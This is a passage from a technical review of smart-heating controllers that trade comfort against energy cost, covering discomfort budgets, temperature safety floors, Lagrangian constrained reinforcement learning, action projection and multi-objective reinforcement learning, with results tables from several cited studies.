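| Budget of 0.050, 13–19 April | 4.8 | 2.7 | 27.3 | 12.6 °C |

The two stricter budgets ended close to their targets, despite an open window that briefly lowered the temperature during the May trial. The loosest budget went partly unused because the weather was mild. The heating hardly ran for the last three days, and the room still didn't get cold enough to use up the allowance. A budget is an upper limit, so leaving some of it unused is not a failure, but the mild weather made this a poor test of whether the controller can hold a house to 4.8 Kelvin-hours a day in January.

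The heat figures cannot establish a saving because the weather and sunshine differed, as Shi and Jones acknowledge. They also tested ordinary soft limits, running each of three slack weights for two days. As they reduced the weight from 50 to 5 to 1, the average violation rose from 0.5 to 1.5 to 5.2 Kelvin-hours a day, though the weather differed between these runs too. A resident choosing among these weights could not have known how much violation to expect from each.

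These trials show that a controller can keep Kelvin-hours near a chosen total in one real home for six days. They did not include a survey of how the residents felt while the controller used the budget.

The update rule also reacts to past cold and does not plan when to use the remaining allowance. It loosens the band whenever there is a surplus, regardless of the electricity price, so the controller may use up the allowance on a night when electricity is cheap and have little left for an evening when it is expensive. Shi and Jones suggest testing the method with changing prices.

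### Ranking the goals

A designer can also rank the goals instead of weighting them. Lexicographic optimisation finds the plans that are best on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to choose among them, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. If comfort comes first in the example with f(v), the controller chooses the plan with zero Kelvin-hours, at a cost of €3. If cost comes first, it chooses the plan that costs €1 and allows the full 4 Kelvin-hours.

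A strict ranking is extreme because the controller would spend any amount of money to avoid the smallest violation. Chen and colleagues note that lexicographic methods can attach a tolerance to each goal. If comfort comes first with a tolerance of 1 Kelvin-hour, the controller allows that much cold and the cost falls to about €2.13. This tolerance is effectively a discomfort budget, and somebody must choose it. Ranking is most useful when one goal should always take priority.

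### Safety floors

Safety deserves that kind of priority more than comfort does. *How Cold Is Too Cold?* (Ade, 2022) reports that in 1987 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended an indoor temperature of 18 °C, and 20 to 21 °C in rooms used by older people. WHO's later housing guidelines again propose 18 °C for the general population in temperate and colder climates. Their chapter on heat cites an earlier working group that found "no demonstrable risk" to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C.

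The evidence for exactly 18 °C is weaker than it may appear from these numbers. Ade reports that the organisation's reviewers could not find the basis for the 1987 recommendation. They concluded from newer studies, with moderate certainty, that warming a cold house benefits health. Ade argues that policies based on an unsupported minimum cause vulnerable people needless distress. The case for a minimum does not depend on the exact figure, though, because a designer can be unsure whether it should be 17 or 19 °C and still be confident that the program should not let an old person get cold for the sake of 40 cents an hour.

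Discomfort from cold ends when the room warms up, and the resident can judge whether the saving was worth it, but an illness caused by cold may not end when the heating comes on, and the person at risk may not feel the danger building up. Nobody can feel the danger in a hot-water tank, which is why the rule described earlier turns the heater to full power below 55 °C, whatever the price. For most people, a price or a budget suits comfort better than a limit, because enforcing a limit at any cost can mean spending €4 to avoid a Kelvin-hour of discomfort that the resident would have accepted for 50 cents. For someone whose illness prevents them from regulating their body temperature, the comfort band may itself be a safety limit.

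Averages are unsuitable for safety limits. A rule that allows violations 5 per cent of the time would permit about nine days below the limit in a six-month winter, and one of those days is enough to freeze a pipe. Like the rule for the water tank, the safety floor should apply to the measured temperature, and the comfort band should not loosen below it. Without this floor, a budget that can loosen a resident's lower limit of 18.5 °C by one degree would allow an occupied room to fall to 17.5 °C.

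The minimum temperature must also be safe when the program's information about the household is wrong. In the simulated Brussels house, the temperature may fall to 16 °C when everyone is scheduled to be out, but a child could be home from school with a fever. Unless the controller has good evidence that nobody is there, 18 °C is the safer minimum.

A temperature floor limits what the program may do to save money, but it need not stop an adult from choosing to sleep in a 16 °C bedroom. The floor cannot keep a home warm during a power cut or after the heat pump breaks down. The controller can then run whatever heating still works and alert the residents, or a relative they have chosen, while there is time to bring in a heater or move someone to a warmer house.

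## Training a learning controller under comfort limits

An MPC program can reject a heating plan if its building model predicts that the room will be too cold. An RL controller normally starts without such a model, so at first it cannot predict that switching off the heat pump at 16:00 will make the room cold at 18:00. It learns this by switching the pump off and letting the temperature fall below the comfort limit.

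A designer can enforce some limits without any learning. If the heat pump must not exceed 3 kilowatts, the program can cut every larger request to 3. A comfort limit is harder to enforce because it applies to the temperature of the room, while the controller chooses only the power of the pump. The power needed to keep the room warm enough depends on the house and the weather in ways the controller has not yet learned.

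This learning takes a lot of experience. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each of their learned controllers on 1.2 million simulated quarter-hours, or about 34 years. They ran 128 simulated houses in parallel, so training took 10 to 13 minutes. Training in simulation doesn't leave any residents cold, but the controller learns the limits of the simulated house, and a real house may lose heat faster.

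### The constrained Markov decision process

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the house, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a measure of violation and a limit on its expected total:

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^k × c_k] ≤ d

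Here π is the policy, J_r is its expected total reward (for instance, the negative of the energy it uses), and c_k is the number of degrees outside the comfort band at step k. E is an average over everything that varies between runs, such as the weather, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. With the value of 0.99 that Liebeskind and colleagues used, a one-degree violation counts half as much if it comes 17 hours later.

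Discounting makes d hard to interpret. A resident could form an opinion about Shi and Jones's budget of 1.92 Kelvin-hours a day, but probably not about the equivalent d, which is roughly 8. A room that is always 0.08 °C outside the band uses that budget each day, and its discounted total is 0.08 / (1 − 0.99) = 8.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method is a popular way to train a policy for a CMDP. It replaces the limit with a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight, called the Lagrange multiplier (λ), as training goes on. Each round has three steps:

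1. The program adjusts the policy to collect more of a combined reward, which is the ordinary reward minus λ times the violation.
2. It estimates the expected violation of the new policy, Ĵ_c.
3. It updates the multiplier: λ ← clip(λ + η × (Ĵ_c − d), 0, λ_max).

The multiplier rises while the estimated violation is above the limit and falls while it is below. The number η sets how fast the multiplier changes, and "clip" keeps it between zero and λ_max, a ceiling the designer chooses.

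On the evening from the previous section, heating costs 1 + (v − 4)²/8 euros if the controller allows v Kelvin-hours of cold. Suppose the limit is 2 Kelvin-hours and the program finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ in every round. That policy allows 4 − 4λ Kelvin-hours when λ is at most 1.

| Round | λ when η = 0.1 | Cold (Kh) | λ when η = 0.5 | Cold (Kh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
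| 2 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.7 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |

With the smaller step, the multiplier approaches €0.50 per Kelvin-hour, the shadow price of this limit, and the cold approaches 2 Kelvin-hours. With the larger step, training alternates forever between a policy that allows twice the permitted cold and one that spends €3 to allow none. The cold averages exactly 2 Kelvin-hours over the rounds, but neither policy produces that amount.

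### Oscillation and violations during training

Real training usually changes the policy only a little in each round, which gives the multiplier another way to overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. The sum is highest when the violation has just fallen to the limit, so the penalty keeps pushing the policy to heat more than the limit requires. The multiplier then falls, and it is too low by the time the violation returns.

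Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier update, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. In their tests on simulated robots, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning, so the extra terms may not solve the problem. Researchers were still working on it in 2026, when Yu, Song and colleagues published *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They note that for a fixed policy the exact multiplier is zero when the violation is below the limit and jumps to its ceiling when the violation is above it, and they propose a smoother response.

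Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) explain in *ReLOAD* that the standard theory allows these swings because it guarantees only that the average of all the policies from training approaches the best solution. They trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit, and in a single run it switched between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging several runs cancelled out the swings and made learning look stable. A designer who needs one policy for a house cannot simply use the average that the theory describes, because averaging the parameters of the neural networks from different rounds does not work.

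Even a multiplier that settles smoothly starts too low. In the example, every policy in the η = 0.1 column breaks the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety matters during training, because the current multiplier can produce an unsafe policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes an alternative, constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to make each policy update safe but needs more computation. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

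### An average over time and weather

A policy that settles exactly on its limit still meets it only on average. A limit of 2 Kelvin-hours an evening permits nine perfect evenings and a tenth with 20 Kelvin-hours, such as five hours at four degrees below the band. Minimising electricity use favours concentrating the cold in the worst weather, because a heat pump needs more electricity for each unit of heat when it is colder outside. A controller can therefore meet the limit by keeping the home comfortable on mild April evenings and letting it get very cold on one in January.

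*Saute RL* shows how far single runs can be from the average. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, an ordinary Lagrangian learner had an average safety cost of about 17 per run, but the cost was at least 51 in a tenth of runs and at least 64 in one in a hundred. The paper's method adds the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes. Its average cost was 0.2, and at least 99 per cent of runs had none, though its task score was slightly lower. The Kelvin-hour account in the previous section also tracks a budget while the controller runs.

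Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so the penalty can be high on a freezing evening and low on a mild one. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a neural network for these multipliers makes the oscillation worse and can penalise safe conditions that resemble dangerous ones.

When a comfort limit applies only on average, the cheapest way to meet it can be one that no household would choose. In the earlier example, plan A costs €3 and causes no discomfort from cold, while plan C costs €1 and causes 4 Kelvin-hours. If the limit is an average of 2 Kelvin-hours per evening, the cheapest solution is to follow plan A on half of all evenings and leave the residents cold under plan C on the other half.

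The multiplier alone cannot produce even this solution. At €0.50 per Kelvin-hour, A and C have the same score, so the combined reward gives the program no reason to choose each of them half the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that in some constrained problems, neither fixed weights nor the usual Lagrangian methods give the best policy. Its solution is to make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating the multiplier after training.

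### Projection

Projection limits the action itself. Before acting, the program uses a model to find the actions that should keep the room inside the band, and replaces the policy's choice with the nearest one.

Suppose the lower limit is 21 °C and the room is at 21.1 °C. The model predicts that the room will lose 0.2 °C over the next 15 minutes with the heat pump off, and that each kilowatt of power will add 0.2 °C. If the policy outputs 0 kilowatts, the predicted temperature is 20.9 °C, so the projection raises the power to 0.5 kilowatts. If the policy outputs 1.5 kilowatts, the projection leaves that unchanged.

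This projection protects the room from the start of training, even while the policy is still choosing actions at random. But it needs the building model that RL was supposed to do without, and it is only as accurate as that model. Looking only one step ahead is also not enough for many homes. If the room is at 19 °C at 17:45 and the limit rises to 21 °C at 18:00, meeting the limit would take 11 kilowatts under the same model, more than many home heat pumps can deliver. The projection would have had to begin hours earlier, particularly with underfloor heating, which warms a room slowly. Chen and colleagues point out that projection becomes approximate or computationally demanding when the requirement concerns long-term or uncertain outcomes.

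### Twelve weights in the Brussels house

Liebeskind and colleagues tested MPC and two standard RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in the simulated Brussels house. They tested each with a soft comfort limit, which put a fixed weight on violations, and a hard one, to separate the effect of the limit's form from the effect of the algorithm. In RL, the hard form was a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero and a ceiling of 100.

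They tried twelve fixed weights from 0.02 to 2. In their units, a weight of 1 equates a Kelvin-hour to 4 kilowatt-hours for the whole house, or €1.20 at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, so the weights range from about 2 cents to €2.40 per Kelvin-hour. They trained every learned controller five times from different random starts. They varied the width of the comfort band and the hours of occupancy from one training week to the next so that a controller could not memorise one schedule.

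At the lowest weights, the optimal policy was to leave the heating off, which resulted in about 2,390 Kelvin-hours of cold in two weeks, an average of seven degrees below the comfort band. Most of the change came as the weight rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, or 6 to 48 cents per Kelvin-hour. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased the learned controllers' energy use by 5 to 9 per cent and cut their comfort violation to about a seventh of its previous level. A published weight therefore means little unless readers know where it lies relative to this range.

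The table gives averages over three two-week test periods.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

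In reinforcement learning (RL), the Lagrangian controllers, which treated comfort limits as hard constraints, used 30 to 33 per cent more energy than controllers that penalised violations with a weight of 2. In model predictive control (MPC), the hard constraint used only about 7 per cent more. The Lagrangian version reduced violation by 43 per cent with the SAC algorithm but by only 11 per cent with DDPG. At €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the extra energy cost roughly €7 for each kelvin-hour of violation avoided with SAC and €22 with DDPG. MPC with a penalty weight of 2 used less energy and had less violation than either Lagrangian controller.

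### Why the multiplier reached its ceiling

Liebeskind and colleagues trained ten Lagrangian controllers, five with each algorithm, and in all ten the multiplier ended at its ceiling of 100. Violation is never negative, so with a limit of zero, the term Ĵ_c − d in the update rule can never lower the multiplier. A training week could also begin with the room outside the band, so every policy had some expected violation and the multiplier kept rising until it reached the ceiling.

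The theory behind the method does not cover a limit of zero violation. Its guarantees commonly assume the Slater condition, which requires at least one policy to meet every limit with room to spare. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) makes this assumption, and Yu and colleagues' bounds on violation need it too. No policy can meet a limit of zero with room to spare, because violation cannot fall below zero.

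Moskovitz and colleagues argue that a limit of zero prevents oscillation because the penalty comes to dominate the reward, but such a limit can still cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of zero in robot tasks where earlier work had used 25. The Lagrangian methods did much worse, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

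In the Brussels house, the controllers that were meant to need no weight thus ended with one fifty times the largest in the sweep. At that weight, a Kelvin-hour outside the band costs about €120, which hardly any household would pay. The researchers set this price through their choice of ceiling. A limit above zero could let the multiplier settle at a lower value, but it would only cap total violation and would no longer require the controller to stay inside the band at every step.

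Controllers trained at a fixed weight of 100 violated the comfort limits less than the Lagrangian controllers did. One possible reason is how the researchers chose the training settings. For the Lagrangian controllers, they chose the settings with the lowest energy use among those with no more violation than the ordinary controller, a much looser standard than zero violation.

Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the form of the limit and its weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differed by at most about 2 per cent in energy use, while changing from the soft to the hard form raised it by 7 to 33 per cent. In RL, that change mostly means raising the weight from 2 to 100, so the finding is largely about the size of the weight. The algorithms differed more in comfort than in energy use. At a weight of 2, the learned controllers violated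 the comfort limit about twice as much as MPC did, but MPC had exact forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, which the learned controllers lacked. The study covers one house in one climate, and forecast errors might change the comparison.

### Three ways to teach the same limit

Chen and colleagues compared a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty and projection in the simulated commercial buildings of the Smart Buildings Challenge. All three used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the same neural network, which set the airflow and heating for each zone. The fixed penalty used the competition's weights. The Lagrangian penalty started from those weights and raised the comfort weight while the average comfort loss exceeded a small limit.

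The researchers tested the policies on four combinations of building and climate that they had kept out of training. The table gives the total score in thousandths, where lower is better, with the part due to comfort loss in brackets.

| Simulated training time | Runs of each version | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
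| 17 months | 3 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 4 years | 3 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 11 years | 2 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 29 years | 2 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The version with projection kept the buildings comfortable from the first test, when the other two versions had about 150 times as much comfort loss. Its early training could therefore focus on saving energy while the others were still learning to keep people comfortable. After about 12 years of simulated training, its performance on energy and carbon began to worsen, and by the end it had the worst score of the three. The buildings stayed comfortable because the projection was still correcting the controller's actions.

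Chen and colleagues did not find the cause of this decline. They suggest that the learning algorithm attributes the result to the action the policy requested, although the building received the corrected one. In the heat pump example, requests for 0, 0.2 and 0.4 kilowatts all become 0.5 and lead to the same bill, so the program cannot learn from the results which request was better. The decline occurred in both runs and also in the training buildings, so unfamiliar buildings do not explain it.

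The gap between theory and training results was clearest with the fixed penalty. The competition's weight on comfort was about four times the shadow price, high enough that the best policy under this penalty would have met the limit. Training with PPO did not find that policy, and the comfort loss remained large, almost as high at the end of training as at the first test. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the signal was too weak, because all the zones in a building shared one reward and a single cold room barely changed it.

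A rising multiplier makes that signal stronger, which may explain why the Lagrangian version eventually did best. Its limit was above zero, so the multiplier could have settled, but it was still rising at the end of training, at 61 in one run and 50 in the other. The comfort loss in training fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. In the test buildings, the loss rose from twice the limit after 11 years to about five times the limit after 29, even though it was still falling in training. A policy can therefore improve average comfort in the buildings it trains on while making others less comfortable.

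Three runs, and later only two, are too few to rank the versions reliably. After four years of training, the scores of individual runs overlapped, and at the end the two Lagrangian runs scored 21 and 35. Projection's large early advantage in comfort is better supported. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the policies from one 11-year run of each version scored 0.035 with the Lagrangian penalty, 0.050 with projection and 0.059 with the fixed penalty. The researchers' MPC controller scored 0.012.

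### What remains of the limit after training

The multiplier normally has no role after training. The finished policy converts readings into a heat pump setting, and nothing in it checks whether the room will stay above 21 °C. Unless a projection or similar check keeps running, the "constraint" in a learned controller is a penalty that shaped its behavior during training. Liebeskind and colleagues' controllers receive the current limits as an input, so they can respond when a resident raises the lower limit to 22 °C, but that response was also learned during training.

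An MPC program with an accurate model and a hard limit keeps the room inside the band at every step where this is possible. A Lagrangian learner has no such guarantee for any particular evening. Its theory covers an average over the training weather, often for an average of many policies, and assumes that the limit can be met with some margin. It does not cover a house that differs from the simulation. Even a high enough penalty weight does not guarantee comfort at every step, because the exact-penalty result applies to the best solution and training may stop at a worse one.

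Researchers can instead try to prove that a finished policy is safe. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained controllers with a weighted penalty for eight simulated houses in Morocco. At least one house was outside the 20 to 26 °C band for 15.4 per cent of the year with PPO and 37.8 per cent with SAC, compared with 46.6 per cent under a simple rule-based controller. For the proof, they retrained the PPO policy with 99 per cent of the weight on comfort, so the proof does not apply to the policies that produced those figures.

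The proof estimates that the next temperature could differ by up to about 1 °C between a recorded situation and a similar unrecorded one. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the band, the temperatures in similar situations should stay inside it too. This requires recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, but Ziadi and colleagues report checking only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The estimate also depends on the strongest reactions seen in the simulated data, and a real house may react more strongly.

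A home with a learned controller therefore still needs the separate safety floor described earlier. To check ordinary comfort, a designer can test the finished policy on winters it was not trained on and report the Kelvin-hours for the worst evening as well as the average.

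## Where learning with several objectives fails

For most of the learned controllers described so far, training fixes the balance between comfort and cost. If the household later wants a different balance, it needs a newly trained controller. Multi-objective reinforcement learning delays the choice of balance until after training.

After each action, the program receives a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. An hour that leaves the room half a degree too cold and costs 30 cents might earn (−0.5, −0.30). The program adds up each objective separately, so each policy has two totals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that when one policy does better on one objective and worse on another, neither policy is better overall until somebody decides how to prioritise the objectives. The program therefore looks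 for a range of policies along the Pareto front, and the resident chooses among them afterwards. To produce this range, it can train a separate policy for each of several sets of weights, or a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

Roijers and colleagues describe situations in which this delay is useful. The weights may be unknown during training but known later. For example, a transport operator may pay for pollution at a price that changes daily, but be unable to compute a new plan every day. An hourly electricity price is a similar case. People may also be unable to state their weights but able to pick from a list of outcomes, because it is easier to choose among real alternatives than to weigh imaginary ones.

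Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to tuning a single reward by trial and error in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The engineer tries only a few of the possible rewards and ends up making a decision that belongs to the people affected. A single score also explains little. If a robot breaks a vase, its program may show only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5 per cent more likely. The owner could then dispute that estimate or the priority given to the dog.

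### Two uses in homes

In *Multi-Objective Deep Q-Networks for Domestic Hot Water Systems Control*, Ibrahim, Lecoeuche and colleagues trained six controllers for an electric water heater, each weighting comfort and cost differently. Every hour, the controller chose to heat a simulated 200-litre tank for 0, 20, 40 or 60 minutes. Its neural network predicted comfort and cost separately for each choice, and the controller applied the weights only when it compared the four choices. The researchers tested the controllers for 12 weeks on hot water use recorded from five real heaters. In the table, a cold draw is a use of hot water below the user's preferred temperature, and savings are relative to a thermostat that keeps the tank between 62 and 65 °C.

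| Weight on comfort | Weight on cost | Cold draws | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 27.2 | 7.1% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 40 | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 99.4 | 8.7% |

With a comfort weight of 0.65, the energy cost fell by about 10 per cent, mostly because the controller moved heating to the cheaper night rate. Lowering the weight from 0.55 to 0.45 more than tripled the cold draws and saved slightly less energy. A resident could see this at once in a table of outcomes, but could not have guessed it from the weights. Neither reward covered *Legionella*, so a real tank would still need the separate 55 °C rule.

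In *A Meta-Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Sustainable Home Energy Management*, Lu, Mannion and Mason used a single policy that takes the objectives' weights as an input. The policy scheduled four hours of water heating a day in a simulated London home with solar panels. Each of those hours that fell between midnight and 8 a.m. earned one comfort point. Electricity was also cheap then, so cost and comfort probably conflicted less than they would in most homes.

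Even so, standard learners trained on one month of data did no better, at the median, than a timer that switched the heater on at a fixed hour. Learners trained on a full year beat the timer. The best version used data from only 12 days, chosen because the solar output had changed, and retrained briefly whenever the output changed again. Lu and colleagues report that this version scored 1,500 comfort points over the year, 2.74 per cent more than the best standard learner. But 1,500 is more than four hours a day can earn in 365 days. The maximum is 1,460 points, which is what the standard learner scored. The totals may cover different numbers of days, in which case the bills are not comparable either.

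### Learning the objectives from comparisons

Both studies needed a formula for comfort. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the rewards from comparisons instead. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and says which stretch is better under those weights. The program fits a reward vector that predicts the answers:

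P(second preferred) = e^(w·R₂) / (e^(w·R₁) + e^(w·R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the learned reward totals for the two stretches, and w·R is the weighted sum of a stretch's totals. If the second stretch's weighted sum is one unit higher, the model predicts that the teacher will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. Once the predictions fit the teacher's choices, the program trains a policy on the learned rewards and keeps collecting comparisons.

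A script that knew the true rewards, not a person, gave every answer in the tests, which used three standard test problems, a simulated energy store and a simulated motorway. The objectives for the energy store were to spend less on electricity and to discharge less often, which prolongs the equipment's life. On this task, the policy trained on learned rewards scored higher, averaged over many weights, than one trained on the true rewards. Mu and colleagues suggest that comparisons are a more flexible guide in a complex system. But the script derived its answers from the true rewards, so its answers held no extra information about what anybody wanted. The learned rewards may have been easier to train on.

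The method also needs many answers from its teacher. Each round used 300 pairs, each compared under 10 sets of weights, for a total of 3,000 answers, while the residents of the Indiana house filed three discomfort forms in a month. The questions are hard too, since few people could say which of two evenings would be better if comfort counted for exactly 70 per cent.

Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons on one objective at a time are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including plans like B in the earlier example, which no weighted sum selects. This suggests an easier question for the resident. The electricity meter shows which evening was cheaper, so the resident only has to say which was more comfortable.

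### An average that no evening resembles

Suppose a controller follows plan A on a quarter of evenings and plan C on the rest. Plan A costs €3.00 and leaves no cold, while plan C costs €1.00 and leaves 4 Kelvin-hours of cold. The mixture averages €1.50 and 3 Kelvin-hours. Plan B also leaves 3 Kelvin-hours but costs €2.20, so the mixture looks 70 cents cheaper for the same comfort. But under the mixture, three in four evenings have 4 Kelvin-hours of cold and the rest have none.

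Whether this matters depends on the household. Take one that hardly minds the first 3 Kelvin-hours, which it values at 10 cents each, but would pay €2 to avoid each one after that. Its total burden for an evening with v Kelvin-hours of cold is

u = cost + 0.10 × min(v, 3) + 2 × max(v − 3, 0)

A designer can apply this formula to the average evening, or apply it to every evening and then take the average.

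| Plan | Burden of the average evening | Average burden of the evenings |
|---|---|---|
| A | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| B | €2.50 | €2.50 |
| C | €3.30 | €3.30 |
| A on a quarter of evenings, C on the rest | €1.80 | €3.23 |

The mixture is the best option in one column and worse than both A and B in the other. Researchers call the first calculation the scalarised expected return (SER), u(E[R]), and the second the expected scalarised return (ESR), E[u(R)], where R is the vector of results and E is the average. The two are always equal for a plain weighted sum, so a designer who uses one doesn't have to choose between them.

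Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who may want to balance time, cost and comfort either over many journeys or on each one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends ESR for choosing a medical treatment, because a patient cares about their own outcome, not the average over patients. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes Roijers and colleagues, who would use SER when "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes".

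ESR suits this household better than SER. Running the heating policy every evening seems to favour SER, but only the money accumulates across evenings. Three cheap evenings help to pay for an expensive one, but a warm Tuesday does not make the fourth Kelvin-hour of cold on Wednesday any less miserable. ESR also treats the bill correctly, because the formula simply adds the cost, so the average cost is the same in either calculation.

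Some methods work on averages by design. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) presents one that replaces fixed weights with a target for each long-run average. About once a day, the program compares the averages so far with the targets and gives more weight to objectives that are missing their targets. The researchers tested it for 180 days in a simulated 50-square-metre room with a heat pump, and chose the weather and occupancy to make the task difficult.

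| Method | Average degrees outside the band | Cost per hour | Humidity violation | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 or less | €0.20 or less | 0.03 or less | 0 |
| Shifting weights | 0.524 | €0.207 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| Fixed, equal weights | 0.612 | €0.195 | 0.020 | 0.116 |
| Lagrangian method | 0.804 | €0.201 | 0.012 | 0.316 |
| Thermostat | 0.003 | €0.115 | 0.190 | 3.208 |

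The shifting weights came closest to the target, and when the researchers changed the target on day 120, the program moved towards the new one without retuning. A household can also understand a target in degrees and euros more easily than a weight. But an average of half a degree adds up to 12 Kelvin-hours a day and, as with any limit on an average, a home could meet it despite a few very cold days.

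The thermostat's result also shows that setting targets does not remove the need to weight the objectives. The thermostat kept the room almost entirely within the temperature band at little more than half the cost, yet it finished farthest from the target. The whole distance comes from humidity, which missed its limit by 0.16. The researchers multiplied humidity by 20 to put the objectives on a similar scale, but a household that cared little about humidity would prefer the thermostat.

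### Missing policies and sudden jumps

A learner that combines its objectives with fixed weights has no incentive to settle on plan B, however long it trains. *gTLO* (2022) calls linear weighting incomplete for this reason.

The same gap makes the choice of plan jump. If a resident moves a slider from 49 to 51 cents per Kelvin-hour, the best of the three plans changes from C to A, and the evening goes from 4 Kelvin-hours of cold to none. Small errors in learning can have the same effect. At 48 cents, C beats A by only 8 cents, so a program that overestimates the cost of C by 10 cents will choose A. If its estimates keep changing as it learns, the house could be cold one week and warm the next without anybody touching the slider.

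A policy that takes the weights as an input can also fail by learning a good behaviour but connecting it to the wrong weights. Lu and colleagues found this in one of their learners. It did well on hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the range of good trade-offs a set of policies covers. But when they set the weights to 0.9 for saving money and 0.1 for comfort, its yearly bill was £854, compared with £775 for a version of the same learner trained on a single month. Hypervolume measures whether the set contains good policies, not whether a resident who moves the slider to "savings" will get the right one.

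*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that using a single network for all preferences can perform poorly when objectives conflict. It instead uses a second network to generate a separate set of policy parameters for each choice of weights. The policies can then differ more, but if the score is still a weighted sum, the method still cannot reach plan B.

The burden formula above would select B, but standard learning methods cannot use it directly. They require the total to be a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current situation and action. The formula doesn't meet this requirement, because another Kelvin-hour at 21:00 costs 10 cents if the evening has had one so far and €2 if it has had three, even when the room, the weather and the price are identical. Ibrahim and colleagues kept to a weighted sum for this reason. A designer can meet the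 requirement by adding the evening's Kelvin-hours so far to the policy's inputs. The program then has more situations to learn about, and Roijers and colleagues warn that such additions can make a problem too large to solve.

### When one objective is rarely reported

A controller that acts every 15 minutes receives 2,880 readings of energy use in 30 days, but it might receive only three reports of discomfort from residents. Suppose it records discomfort as 1 when a report arrives and 0 otherwise. A prediction that nobody is ever uncomfortable will then be wrong in about one step in a thousand. Because training reduces the average prediction error, it will do little to correct that prediction and will mostly improve predictions of energy use.

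Ibrahim and colleagues' training rule adds the prediction errors for comfort and cost together. This was reasonable in their simulation, where both rewards arrived every hour and the researchers had scaled them to a similar size. With real comfort reports, cost would dominate under the same rule even if the designer gave comfort the larger weight. The weight applies only after the network has made its predictions, so it cannot correct for discomfort that the network never learned to predict.

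A similar imbalance arises because savings can be measured more precisely than comfort. One bill can show that a plan saves 10 cents. Ratings vary much more, and an earlier section put the standard deviation of a single comfort vote at roughly 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points between two heating plans, a program would need about 480 independent ratings under each. With fewer ratings, it cannot reliably distinguish a loss of comfort that small from noise, even though the saving is certain.

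Mu and colleagues tested learned rewards in a game where an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies, and where nearly every step earns nothing. The learned rewards covered the range of trade-offs less well than the true rewards did. The researchers attribute this partly to errors in modelling the rare steps that earn a reward.

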